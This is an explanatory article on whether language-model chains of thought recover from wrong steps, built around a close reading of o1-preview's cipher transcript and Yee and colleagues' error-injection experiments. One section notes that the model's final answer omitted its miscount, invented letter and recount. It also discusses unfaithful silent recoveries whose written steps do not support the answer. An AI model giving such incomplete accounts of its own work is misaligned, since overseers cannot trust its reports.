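# Can chain-of-thought reasoning recover from hallucinated intermediate steps? The o1 cipher example and the evidence on self-correction

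## What a chain of thought is and why a wrong step can persist

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. It can answer a question directly or first write out intermediate steps, such as sums, deductions and remarks on what to try next. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and writing one improves a model's results on many problems that take several steps. A model sometimes writes a false step but can still reach the right answer. In September 2024, OpenAI published a transcript in which its model o1-preview, while decoding a cipher, miscounted the letters of a word, invented a letter to fit the count, and then counted again. Researchers have run experiments on how often models recover from such errors, which errors they correct, and whether the written steps cause the correction.

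### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes the procedure formally. The model uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text.

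Nothing in this procedure marks a token as true or false. For example, a model might be asked how many pencils a shop has if it has three boxes of 12 and 5 loose pencils, and write that 3 × 12 = 38. The model then computes every later token from a text that contains the 38 as well as the 3 and the 12, and "38 + 5 = 43" is a good continuation of that text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses Ortega and colleagues' term "self-delusion" for this effect, in which the model treats its own earlier output as part of the input, so errors in that output carry forward.

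The order of writing matters too. The same paper gives a puzzle in which a pencil costs $2 more than a pen and the two together cost $2.50. The prompt requires the price of the pen first and the explanation second. The right answer is 25 cents. A model that starts with 50 cents has fixed its answer before doing any arithmetic, and it must then write the explanation with the wrong figure already in the text. In a chain of thought, the working comes before the answer, and each partial result becomes input for the next one, whether it is right or wrong.

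Ordinary training gives a model no direct practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In teacher-forcing, the standard training method, the model predicts each token from the correct text before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this from how the model writes in use, when it continues its own text, including any mistakes.

### What a reasoning model adds

A short phrase in the prompt can get an ordinary model to write a chain of thought. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the standard one, "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model doesn't need the phrase because its developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

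*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced o1 as a model of this type. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI also wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", but it was describing its own product, and the announcement gives exam scores but no figure for how often o1 corrects its mistakes.

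Even after the training, a reasoning model can only add to the end of its text. If it multiplies again and gets 36, it cannot replace the earlier 38, but it can write "wait, 3 × 12 is 36" further down. The text then contains both figures, and the later steps depend on which one the model uses.

A model can't erase an early error from the text it has written, but it can still reach a correct answer. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says that an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself" and may therefore spread through the rest of the reasoning. However, a commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a model can write down a wrong answer, then revise it and finish correctly. In such a chain, the probability of error rises and then falls.

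### The argument that errors compound

The commenter was replying to Yann LeCun, the computer scientist most often associated with the claim that errors in generated text must accumulate. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes another version of the slide, which includes the condition "assuming independence of errors".

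Bachmann and Nagarajan trace forms of this idea to machine-learning papers from 2006 and 2010. In their example, each token has a 1% chance of being wrong (e = 0.01) and the text is 200 tokens long (n = 200), so the chance that it contains no wrong token is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

The algebra is the same for reasoning steps as for tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. A model that gets each step right with probability p has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 690 at 99.9%. So even under the argument's own assumptions, a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of task a model can complete, though that length remains limited.

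Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the formula's assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the first. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and argue that most of the risk of error is in those tokens. If 18 tokens in 200 each had a 1% chance of being wrong and the others had none, the chance of an error-free text would be 83%, compared with 13% if all 200 had that 1% chance. These figures show only the direction of the effect, because Arbuzov and colleagues expect the error rate on the important tokens to be higher than average. They describe their account as a synthesis, and no one has yet measured its terms together on a single benchmark.

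The last assumption is the one that matters for recovery. (1 − e)^n is the probability that a chain contains no errors, and it equals the probability of a right answer only if every error makes the final answer wrong.

LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate*, in which Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a more careful argument. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, found that accuracy collapsed as the problems grew, and offered two propositions to explain why. The first covers problems where one operation is applied n separate times and the results are combined into a single answer. If each application fails independently with probability ε, the chance that all are right is (1 − ε)^n, as in LeCun's formula, and the combined answer is rarely correct when any of the results are wrong.

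The second proposition concerns an operation that a model applies n times in a row, each time to the previous result. Here Dziri and colleagues do allow for recovery, with a probability of at most c per step. Write s_n for the probability that the result is correct after n steps. It can be correct because it was correct before and the step went well, or because it was wrong before and the step happened to put it right. Adding the two gives

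s_n ≤ (1 − ε)·s_(n−1) + c·(1 − s_(n−1)),

and as n grows the bound on s_n settles at c/(c + ε). They then take c to be far smaller than ε, which brings the limit close to zero. So "no repair" isn't quite their claim. They claim that repair happens only by luck, when an operation on a wrong number yields the result that the right number would have given.

In that proof, the operation receives only the wrong number. A model writing a chain of thought can also see the question, the 3 and the 12, because the same rule that keeps the 38 in the text keeps them too. Only experiments can show whether a model uses them.

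### Adding repair to the calculation

If repair isn't just luck, we can model a chain as either correct or in error after each step. It moves from correct to error with probability e and from error back to correct with probability r. In the long run it makes these two moves equally often, so e times the share of steps in a correct state equals r times the share in error. The correct share is therefore r/(e + r), which is Dziri and colleagues' limit with r in place of c. For e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, it is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. On average, the chain stays correct for 100 steps and then stays in error for five.

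The result depends heavily on r. The table keeps e at 0.01 and starts each chain in a correct state.

| Chance of repair per step (r) | Average length of a stretch in error | Chance of a correct state at step 200 | Long-run share in a correct state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | permanent | 13% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 19% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 51% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 83% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 95% | 95% |

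In every row, the chance of completing 200 steps without an error is 13%. So at r = 0.2, about six in seven of the chains that are correct at step 200 were wrong at some earlier step.

This calculation is an illustration. The value 0.2 does not come from an experiment, and the calculation assumes that each step depends on earlier ones only through the current state, that e and r stay constant, and that all errors are alike. There is evidence against each assumption.

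Sinha and colleagues tested whether e stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total with no working shown. They then edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when that share was larger, even though each turn was scored only on whether the new addition was right. The effect also appeared in larger models, but not in models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer. That result is encouraging, but the planted errors were in the answers from earlier turns, not in the reasoning the model was writing at the time.

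Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, also found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely on puzzles that require tracking a changing arrangement exactly. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for this effect, in which the error rate grows by a fixed factor at every step. If the rate starts at 1% and grows by 1% of its current value per step, it would be about 7% at step 200. Those two values are arbitrary, and the paper does not fit the formula to data.

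The value of r seems to vary with how a model uses its own text. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) tested models that solved problems by writing out a series of intermediate states, and varied how often they wrote one. Models that wrote their state frequently passed an error in one state on to the next. When the experimenters inserted a state from a different problem, these models tended to ignore the earlier reasoning and simplify that state correctly. Models that wrote less often were more likely to recover from a wrong state, but their written steps were less accurate overall. A high r can therefore come from careful checking or from paying less attention to what the model has written.

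Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, used the two-state picture to build a model that scores a solution step by step. It estimates a "break" and a "repair" probability separately for each step, so neither has to be constant. When they fixed the repair probability at zero, the model did worse on all four of their tests, by between 0.8 and 3.3 percentage points. The drop is small, but it suggests that real solutions contain repairs worth modelling. It does not show how common repairs are. Data on that are scarce, partly because, as Gan and colleagues note, the people who marked a widely used collection of solutions stopped at the first error.

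### What can happen to a wrong step

The number r also combines two kinds of recovery. In *explicit recovery*, the model's text identifies the wrong step and replaces it, as in "wait, 3 × 12 is 36, so the total is 41". In *silent recovery*, the final answer is right although the text never identifies the error, as in "3 × 12 = 38, and 38 + 5 = 41". In *propagation*, later steps use the wrong result, giving a total of 43. A chain can also propagate an error for many lines before it recovers. Yee and colleagues call explicit recovery "faithful" and silent recovery "unfaithful", because after a silent recovery the written steps no longer support the answer.

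Silent recovery can be common. Dziri and colleagues found that when models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from the training examples, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the working. They suspected that the models had memorised many products from their original training data. Anyone who estimates r from final answers alone would count all of these cases as repairs.

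The kind of error should matter as well. A *computational mistake* is a wrong operation on correct inputs, such as 3 × 12 = 38. A *hallucinated step* presents something as given or known when it has no support in the prompt, earlier valid steps, or fact, such as saying that the shop keeps two spare pencils in a drawer. The model can redo the multiplication because the 3 and the 12 are still in the text, but a hallucinated step may leave nothing to recalculate, so there is little reason to expect the same r for both.

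## The cipher example: a miscount, an invented letter and a recount

OpenAI published the cipher transcript on 12 September 2024, in the post that announced o1. OpenAI wrote there that o1 learns to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try something else when an approach fails. It included chains of thought from o1-preview as illustrations. The cipher example suits a close reading because its main error is a miscount of letters, which anyone can check by hand.

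### The puzzle and its rule

The prompt contains a line of ciphertext, oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx, and its plaintext, "Think step by step". It asks the model to use this example to decode a second line:

oyekaijzdf aaptcg suaokybhai ouow aqht mynznvaatzacdfoulxxz

The prompt doesn't explain the cipher. OpenAI's *Lära sig resonera med LLM:er* (2024), the Swedish version of the announcement, includes the whole demonstration, which begins with an attempt by the older model GPT-4o. GPT-4o split the second line into words, suggested that the pattern involved selecting or transforming letters, and asked the user for more rules without decoding anything.

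Each successive pair of letters in the ciphertext stands for the letter whose position in the alphabet (a = 1 to z = 26) is the average of theirs. The first pair, o and y, is 15 and 25, which average to 20, or T.

Many pairs have the same mean, so the cipher can write one letter in several ways. The word "step" occurs twice in the example, as rtqwainr and as mynzbhhx, and the two versions have no pair in common. A solver who only memorised the pairs in the example could decode 8 of the 27 letters in the second line, and would need the arithmetic to get the rest.

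o1-preview took a while to find it. It saw that each ciphertext word was twice as long as its plaintext word, and tried taking every other letter. The first word then gives either "ofdid" or "yjnsr", and neither leads to "Think". It then matched each pair of ciphertext letters to one plaintext letter and looked for a calculation that would turn o and y into T. Adding 15 and 25 gave 40, but T is 20. Subtracting gave 10. The model wondered whether the word was an anagram of "Thinkfiles", dropped the idea as unlikely, and went back to the numbers. Taking the sum modulo 26, which means keeping the remainder after dividing by 26, gave 14, or N. The model had written 40 and 20 on neighbouring lines without halving the 40. It thought of the average only after noticing that o is five letters before T and y is five letters after it.

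The model presented each of these failed hypotheses as a guess, checked it against the known plaintext, and dropped it when it didn't fit, so none of them could propagate as errors. The later trouble came from a number that the model presented as a fact.

Having found the averaging rule on the first pair, o1-preview tested it on the other 14 pairs in the example.

| Ciphertext word | Mean of each pair | Plaintext |
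|---|---|---|
| oyfjdnisdr | oy 20, fj 8, dn 9, is 14, dr 11 | Think |
| rtqwainr | rt 19, qw 20, ai 5, nr 16 | step |
| acxz | ac 2, xz 25 | by |
| mynzbhhx | my 19, nz 20, bh 5, hx 16 | step |

All 15 letters fit the rule. A rule that produced letters at random would match about one letter in 26, so the model had very good evidence for its rule before it started decoding the message.

### From 20 letters to 22

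The model next worked out how long each word of the message would be. It correctly counted 10, 6, 10, 4 and 4 letters in the first five ciphertext words, but it counted 22 in the last word, mynznvaatzacdfoulxxz, which has 20. It divided the 22 letters into 11 pairs and so expected an 11-letter plaintext word. The arithmetic was valid, but the miscount made the expected length wrong.

This caused no errors at first. The model decoded the first five words as THERE, ARE, THREE, RS and IN, none of which depends on the length of the sixth word.

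When the model reached the sixth word, it repeated the count of 22 letters and listed the pairs: my, nz, nv, aa, tz, ac, df, ou, lx, xz. This list was correct and complete, and averaging the 10 pairs would have given STRAWBERRY and finished the puzzle. Instead, the model wrote that it had "missed some letters", although the list was short only compared with the false count.

The model then correctly copied out the word one letter at a time, but wrote underneath that the total was 22. It made a new list of pairs, which began like the old one but ended lx, xx, z, with three x's where the ciphertext word has two. The extra x brought the list to the expected 11 lines, although the last line held only one letter. The transcript can't show why the model produced that x. But the model made no mistakes when it copied the word letter by letter, and the third x appeared only when it was grouping the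 letters into an expected 11 pairs.

The model listed the pairs eight times before decoding them. Every list has the same first nine pairs, from my to lx, so the table shows only what comes after lx.

| List | After lx | The model's next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | xz (correct) | Writes that it missed some letters |
| 2 | xx, z | Counts 21 letters, against the 22 it expects |
| 3 | xx, z | Notices that the z has no partner |
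| 4 | xx, z | Concludes that a letter is missing |
| 5 | xz (correct) | Rejects the 10 pairs because it expects 11 |
| 6 | xx, z | Repeats that there are 22 letters |
| 7 | xx, z | Suggests that there may be no extra x, then numbers the letters |
| 8 | xz (correct) | Accepts the 10 pairs and decodes them |

The correct list appears three times, and the model rejected it twice. It wrote eight times that there were 22 letters before abandoning that count. The miscount is a computational mistake, but the third x might count as a hallucinated step or a copying error.

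### What the wrong list would have produced

The model never decoded the list with the extra x. If it had, the pair xx would have averaged to 24, which is X, and the last word would have come out as STRAWBERRX, with an unpaired z left over.

The error would have been harder to catch if the model had added two x's instead of one, so that the list ended lx, xx, xz. The list would then have had 22 letters in 11 full pairs, matching the false count, and counting the letters again would not have exposed the error. The decoded word would have been STRAWBERRXY, and only its strange spelling would have given the model a reason to look again. So the recovery in the transcript was partly luck, because the model invented too few letters to match its own count.

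### How the model got out

The model began to recover when it counted 21 letters in the second list instead of the 22 it expected. From then on, it repeatedly returned to this mismatch or to the unpaired z.

A contradiction between two statements shows that at least one of them is false, but it doesn't show which one. For most of this passage, o1-preview kept the count and tried to change the pairs. It considered treating the z as an extra letter, pairing it with the preceding x, adding an f or a z that it might have overlooked, and letting "xx" and "z" overlap. Pairing the z with the preceding x was correct and produced the fifth list. The model first counted 11 pairs in that list, then saw that there were 10, and dropped the correct pairing because it had miscounted the plaintext word as having 11 letters.

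The chain of thought first raised the possibility of an error in the model's own writing after the seventh list, with the suggestion that there was no extra x and that the model might have "miswrote". The model then wrote the letters of the word in a column, numbered them from 1 to 20, and got a total of 20. The chain of thought still showed uncertainty, with a note that an 11-letter word had been expected and that 10 letters "may be acceptable".

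The recovery is explicit, though hesitant. The model got the right number from the letters in the prompt, so this isn't the lucky kind of repair that Dziri and colleagues allowed for in their proof.

The model could find the error because it recounted the letters of the word as the user had typed it in the prompt. If it had numbered the letters in its own faulty list, it would have reached 21, with the third x still among them. Nothing in that list marks one x as the invented one.

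Before the recount, the model had already gone back to the problem statement and copied the word correctly, but it wrote "22 letters" directly below, so having the source available wasn't enough. The numbered column differed because it put a running total beside each letter. Each line only added one to the line above, so the model no longer had to judge the length of a 20-letter string all at once, and the steps behind the final total were written out.

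The original miscount may have happened because a language model doesn't receive a word as separate letters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) describes how a common method of splitting text merges every two to four consecutive letters into one token. It also tests counting with separators that give each letter its own token. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) rejects this explanation for miscounts in words. In its experiments, models given a word as separate characters did no better at such counting tasks, and some did worse.

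The transcript doesn't settle that dispute. The model twice wrote 22 directly under a version of the word with spaces between the letters, so separating the letters didn't fix the count. But it had already written 22 three times by then, and may have been repeating the figure rather than counting again.

The meaning of the message may also have helped. By the time the model reached the last word, it had decoded THERE ARE THREE RS IN, and "strawberry" makes that sentence true. After the recount, it wrote that STRAWBERRY "makes sense" and no longer treated the missing eleventh letter as a problem. The word appears in the written text only after the recount, so there it confirmed the repair rather than prompting it. The model may have anticipated the word earlier without writing it down, but the transcript can't show whether it did. A likely word can also mislead a model by pulling it away from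 the letters it should decode. This effect is relevant to the shift-cipher experiments in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024).

### A similar recovery in algebra

*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains a similar example. The researchers tried to reproduce some of o1's behavior by training a smaller model on 327 solutions that included wrong turns and corrections as well as the successful steps. In the example, that model answers a problem about multiplying two polynomials, in which it must find the unknown numbers a and b by matching coefficients.

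The model correctly finds that b = 2. Solving −8 = −6 + 10 + 4a should then give 4a = −12 and a = −3, but the model writes 4a = −14 and a = −3.5. Its next check should have exposed the error, because these values make the right-hand side of −16 = −10 + ab equal −17, but the model writes that the equation "checks". The following check requires −2a to equal 6, but it equals 7. This time the model identifies the contradiction, solves 6 = −2a directly, and gets a = −3.

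As in the cipher example, a mismatch between two numbers started the repair, and the model got the right value from an equation still in the text. The first check shows how easily this can fail, because a contradiction helps only if the model detects it. The model also never found its original error. It replaced −3.5 with −3 because a second equation gave it another way to calculate a, and it left the line with 4a = −14 uncorrected. Qin and colleagues chose this example to present their own method, so, like OpenAI's transcript, it is a poor guide to how often such recoveries happen.

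### Smaller slips

o1-preview also made several errors in the cipher transcript that had no effect on the answer, and it treated them in different ways.

Near the start, the model wrote that "Think step by step" has 18 letters, not counting spaces. The phrase has 15 letters, or 18 characters with spaces. The model then counted word by word, got 5 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 15, and continued with that number. It never wrote that 18 was wrong, so a researcher who searched the text for admissions of error would find the repair of the 22 but miss this one.

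The model's totals of 18 and 22 were both too high, and it gave each for a string of more than ten letters without showing its working. It counted every shorter word correctly. Breaking the task into parts fixed both errors, by words in one case and by letters in the other, which fits OpenAI's description of a model that learns to split a hard step into simpler ones. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest looking for one in long strings counted without shown working.

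The model also rechecked two steps that were already correct. While testing the pair dn, it found a mean of 9, noted that i is the ninth letter, and then wrote that the result "seems off by 1". It repeated the division, got 9 again, and accepted the match. In the fourth word of the message, it wrote that RS made no sense, decoded the two pairs again, and got the same letters. It then used the neighbouring words to work out that they meant "R's". The cipher encodes only letters, so the apostrophe in the final answer is an interpretation.

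While looking for a method, the model wrote "Given the time constraints" as a reason to start with patterns, although the prompt sets no time limit. The model never withdrew the remark, but the error did no harm because looking for patterns was a sensible way to begin anyway.

### What the word "wait" signals

*What does O1’s Thought Look Like?*, an analysis by GAIR, the research lab behind *O1 Replication Journey*, measured all eight chains of thought that OpenAI published. The cipher chain has 8,915 tokens on 668 lines. It has the most lines of the eight and the second most tokens, after the mathematics example's 18,751. The passage from the first list of pairs to the recount, which establishes the length of one word, takes up about 135 lines, or roughly a fifth of the chain.

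GAIR also counted frequent words, and found "Wait" 13 times and "Alternatively" 21 times in the cipher chain. Qin and colleagues read both words as signs that the model can reflect and correct itself. The 13 uses of "Wait" in the transcript support that reading only in part:

- Two lead to the end of a mistake. One resolves the false alarm over the letter i, and the other begins the recount.
- Two point to a real problem, namely the 21 letters and the z without a partner.
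- Two make matters worse. One introduces the claim that the first, correct list was missing letters. The other brings back the extra x just after the model had returned to the correct pairs.
- The remaining seven introduce ideas, return to the problem statement, or go over results that were already right.

Most uses of "Alternatively" introduce new guesses before the model has found the averaging rule. Counting such words shows how often a model reconsiders, but not whether it was wrong before it reconsidered or right afterwards.

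### What a user would have seen

After the chain of thought, o1-preview wrote a separate answer for the user. The answer explains the averaging rule, decodes each word in turn, and lists the 10 correct pairs for STRAWBERRY. It doesn't mention the 22 letters, the third x or the recount.

That answer would have been most of what users of the released product saw. OpenAI decided to hide the raw chains of thought and show a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the hidden text. It also said it taught the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain in its answer. In this case, those ideas were the rule and the pairs, so the answer reads as if the model had solved the puzzle without difficulty. Someone who had only the answer would record a success and see no sign that the model had recovered from an error.

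### How far one transcript goes

The transcript shows that o1-preview could recover in this way at least once. It isn't evidence of how often the model did so, because OpenAI selected its examples to show the model's strengths and didn't report how many other attempts there were or how they ended.

Shortly after the release, Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s New “Strawberry” AI Is Still Making Idiotic Mistakes*, wrote that early testers outside the company had found o1-preview still struggling with basics such as counting letters. These reports are anecdotes too, and people who look for failures select their examples just as a developer does. Still, they suggest that the miscount in the cipher example was not an isolated error, and that the model didn't always catch such errors.

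The demonstration also can't show that reinforcement learning produced the recovery. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, which stopped before decoding any letters and so never had a miscount to correct. A fairer test would give the same faulty count to two versions of one model, one with the training and one without, and compare how often each corrected it.

Outside researchers can no longer gather transcripts from the same model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 28 April 2025 that it would retire o1-preview, and shut it down in its developer service on 28 July 2025. The full o1 model is due to be shut down on 23 October 2026. Even while o1-preview was available, users could see only a summary of its reasoning. They could have repeated the prompt many times and counted the right answers, but they could not have counted the errors that the model made and then repaired.

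## How a hallucinated step differs from a computational mistake

In OpenAI's cipher transcript, the count of 22 was a computational mistake. The third x was a hallucinated letter, which the model apparently produced to fit that count. Many published definitions would call both errors hallucinations, because they classify a false statement by what it conflicts with, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

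### What the definitions cover

Research on programs that summarize or rewrite a source text commonly distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If an article says that regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that says 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds news of Chinese COVID-19 vaccine trials, which the article never mentions, contains an extrinsic one. The added news may be true, so a hallucination under this definition need not be false.

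People often ask a chatbot questions without giving it a source text, and later surveys adapted the terms. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's instructions, the context or the response's own logic. Its example of a logical conflict is a step-by-step solution of an equation, so an algebra mistake can count as a hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps this category.

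*HalluLens* (2025) argues that such surveys confuse hallucination with falsehood. It judges intrinsic hallucinations against the prompt and extrinsic ones against the training data. By this standard, a model that accurately repeats outdated training data is wrong but isn't hallucinating. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) similarly argues that the split between factuality and faithfulness confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it.

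In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of errors. They add that "not all errors are hallucinations", but their definition covers miscounts. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Two other chatbots did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. The right answer is 1, and Kalai and colleagues class the wrong ones as intrinsic hallucinations because they contradict the prompt. In a talk of the same title, Vempala, a co-author, used "hallucination" even more broadly, for any invalid output.

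| Definition | Miscount of letters in the prompt | Invented birthday | True fact that the prompt doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* | Faithfulness | Factuality | Not a hallucination |
| *HalluLens* | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Not a hallucination if the training data support it |
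| Kalai and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Not a hallucination |

Only Kalai and colleagues discuss letter counts, so the other entries in that column are inferences from the definitions. Researchers who grade mathematical solutions usually treat a miscount differently. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), for example, has a separate category for calculation errors, meaning mistakes in arithmetic or algebra "despite a correct setup and plan", and a miscount fits that description well.

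### Missing facts and failed procedures

Kalai and colleagues also discuss what causes errors, and there they separate the miscount from the invented birthday. Their argument starts from an easier task than writing, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Suppose that half the statements in a test are valid and half are random errors. A language model can take the test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above a fixed threshold. In the simplest case, they prove that

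error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is also small after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. When both are small, a model that often fails to tell valid statements from errors must also often write errors.

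A model can fail the test for several reasons. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Letter counting follows a rule, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the wrong DEEPSEEK answers to a "poor model", meaning one that fits the task badly. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets the count right by spelling out the word and checking each letter, much as o1-preview did with its numbered column. Kalai and colleagues write that R1 counts letters reliably, though they quote only one chain of thought.

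Whether a model can recover from an error depends more on what caused the error than on what it is called. Writing out more steps can fix a failed procedure, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when it was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. Comparing the three answers would show that the model was guessing, but it wouldn't give the right date.

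The best way to fix such an error may be to withdraw the claim. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the model would lose nine points for a wrong answer.

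### The evidence an error leaves behind

We can sort errors by what a model could use to correct them. The earlier pencil shop example can illustrate each kind.

- **The correct value is in the text.** The prompt says that a box holds 12 pencils, and the model later writes 15. It can read the prompt again.
- **The model can recompute the value.** The model writes that 3 × 12 = 38 and can redo the multiplication.
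- **The value rests on memory alone.** The prompt says that each box holds a gross of pencils, and the model writes that a gross is 100. A gross is 144, but nothing in the text gives that number.

Computational mistakes belong in the second group. Hallucinated steps can belong in the first, when the model invents something that the prompt contradicts, like the extra x, or in the third, when it invents something about the outside world.

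This sorting is an inference from how models use text, and none of the works above proposes it. It predicts that models will repair errors in the first group most often and errors in the third least often.

### Altered numbers in correct solutions

Yee and colleagues tested part of this prediction by directly varying the evidence for the right value. Their exact rates are out of date because the models they tested, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, came out in 2023 and 2024 and were not reasoning models.

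Each model first solved arithmetic word problems from four public collections. The researchers kept solutions with valid reasoning and a correct answer, and sampled 300 for each model on each collection. They then changed a number in each solution, usually by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3, deleted everything after it, and had the same model continue. They checked by hand that the changed number affected the answer, so a correct final answer meant the model had recovered.

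For GPT-4, the researchers compared errors in three places. A *copying error* changed a number that was correct earlier in the text. In one problem, a 10-acre farm grows 5 tons of grapes per acre. The researchers changed the 5 to a 7 where the solution restated it, but the model still multiplied 10 by 5.

A *calculation error* changed a new result only where it first appeared. A *propagated calculation error* also changed it where the solution next used it. In one example of a propagated error, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The altered solution twice gave Samantha $123 instead of $125. GPT-4 used the $123 to calculate that Daisy had $173. In the final sum, it used the correct $125 for Samantha but kept the incorrect $173 for Daisy, so it answered $398 instead of $400.

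The table shows the share of GPT-4's responses that reached the right answer. Each figure comes from between 203 and 295 responses. The figures in brackets split that share into what Yee and colleagues call faithful and unfaithful recoveries.

| Problem collection | Copying error | Calculation error | Propagated calculation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99.32% (72.54 + 26.78) | 77.73% (68.42 + 9.31) | 32.54% (25.42 + 7.12) |
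| ASDiv | 97.45% (66.79 + 30.65) | 74.34% (51.33 + 23.01) | 52.71% (16.26 + 36.45) |
| SVAMP | 97.71% (67.56 + 30.15) | 76.54% (55.14 + 21.40) | 54.47% (13.62 + 40.85) |
| GSM8K | 94.98% (58.06 + 36.92) | 78.57% (51.79 + 26.78) | 26.45% (12.81 + 13.63) |

The first two columns fit the prediction. GPT-4 recovered from nearly all copying errors and about three quarters of calculation errors. But part of the difference may arise because a model can recover from a copying error without noticing it. It only has to take the number from the question the next time it needs it, as GPT-4 did with the grapes.

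The third column shows that the sorting is incomplete. After a propagated calculation error, the inputs are still in the text and the model can redo the sum, but recovery was 22 to 52 percentage points lower than after a single calculation error. Yee and colleagues attribute this to the wrong value appearing twice, which makes it look more trustworthy. But the model was also further from the faulty step by then, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of repetition and distance.

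The experiment does not include the third group of errors, those that depend on memory, because all the altered values were numbers that the model had read or calculated.

### Larger errors and noisier text

A model also has to detect some sign that a number is wrong before it will use the evidence against it. Yee and colleagues tested this by adding either 1 or 101 to the same numbers. Adding 101 can produce an obviously implausible value, such as a farm that grows 106 tons of grapes per acre rather than 6. The larger error raised recovery rates for every model on all four collections, from 73–79% to 94–100% for GPT-4, from 58–68% to 83–97% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 32–62% to 79–93% for Llama 3. The correct value was no easier to find after the larger error, so the improvement probably came from detection.

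In another test, the researchers replaced 10 random characters in the text before the error, leaving all digits unchanged. These typos gave no clue about which number was wrong, but they could make mistakes seem more likely in general. Recovery rose by 5 to 13 points for GPT-4, by 5 to 10 points for Llama 3, and from 62–70% to almost 100% for Claude 3 Opus. An instruction to notice and fix mistakes had less effect, with small gains for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and no detectable change for Llama 3.

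### Why visible and silent repairs responded differently

Faithful recoveries in this experiment include more than explicit recoveries, in which the model writes that it made an error. They also include responses in which the model redoes the calculation without comment or writes the right number directly after the wrong one. In an unfaithful recovery, no visible step accounts for the right value.

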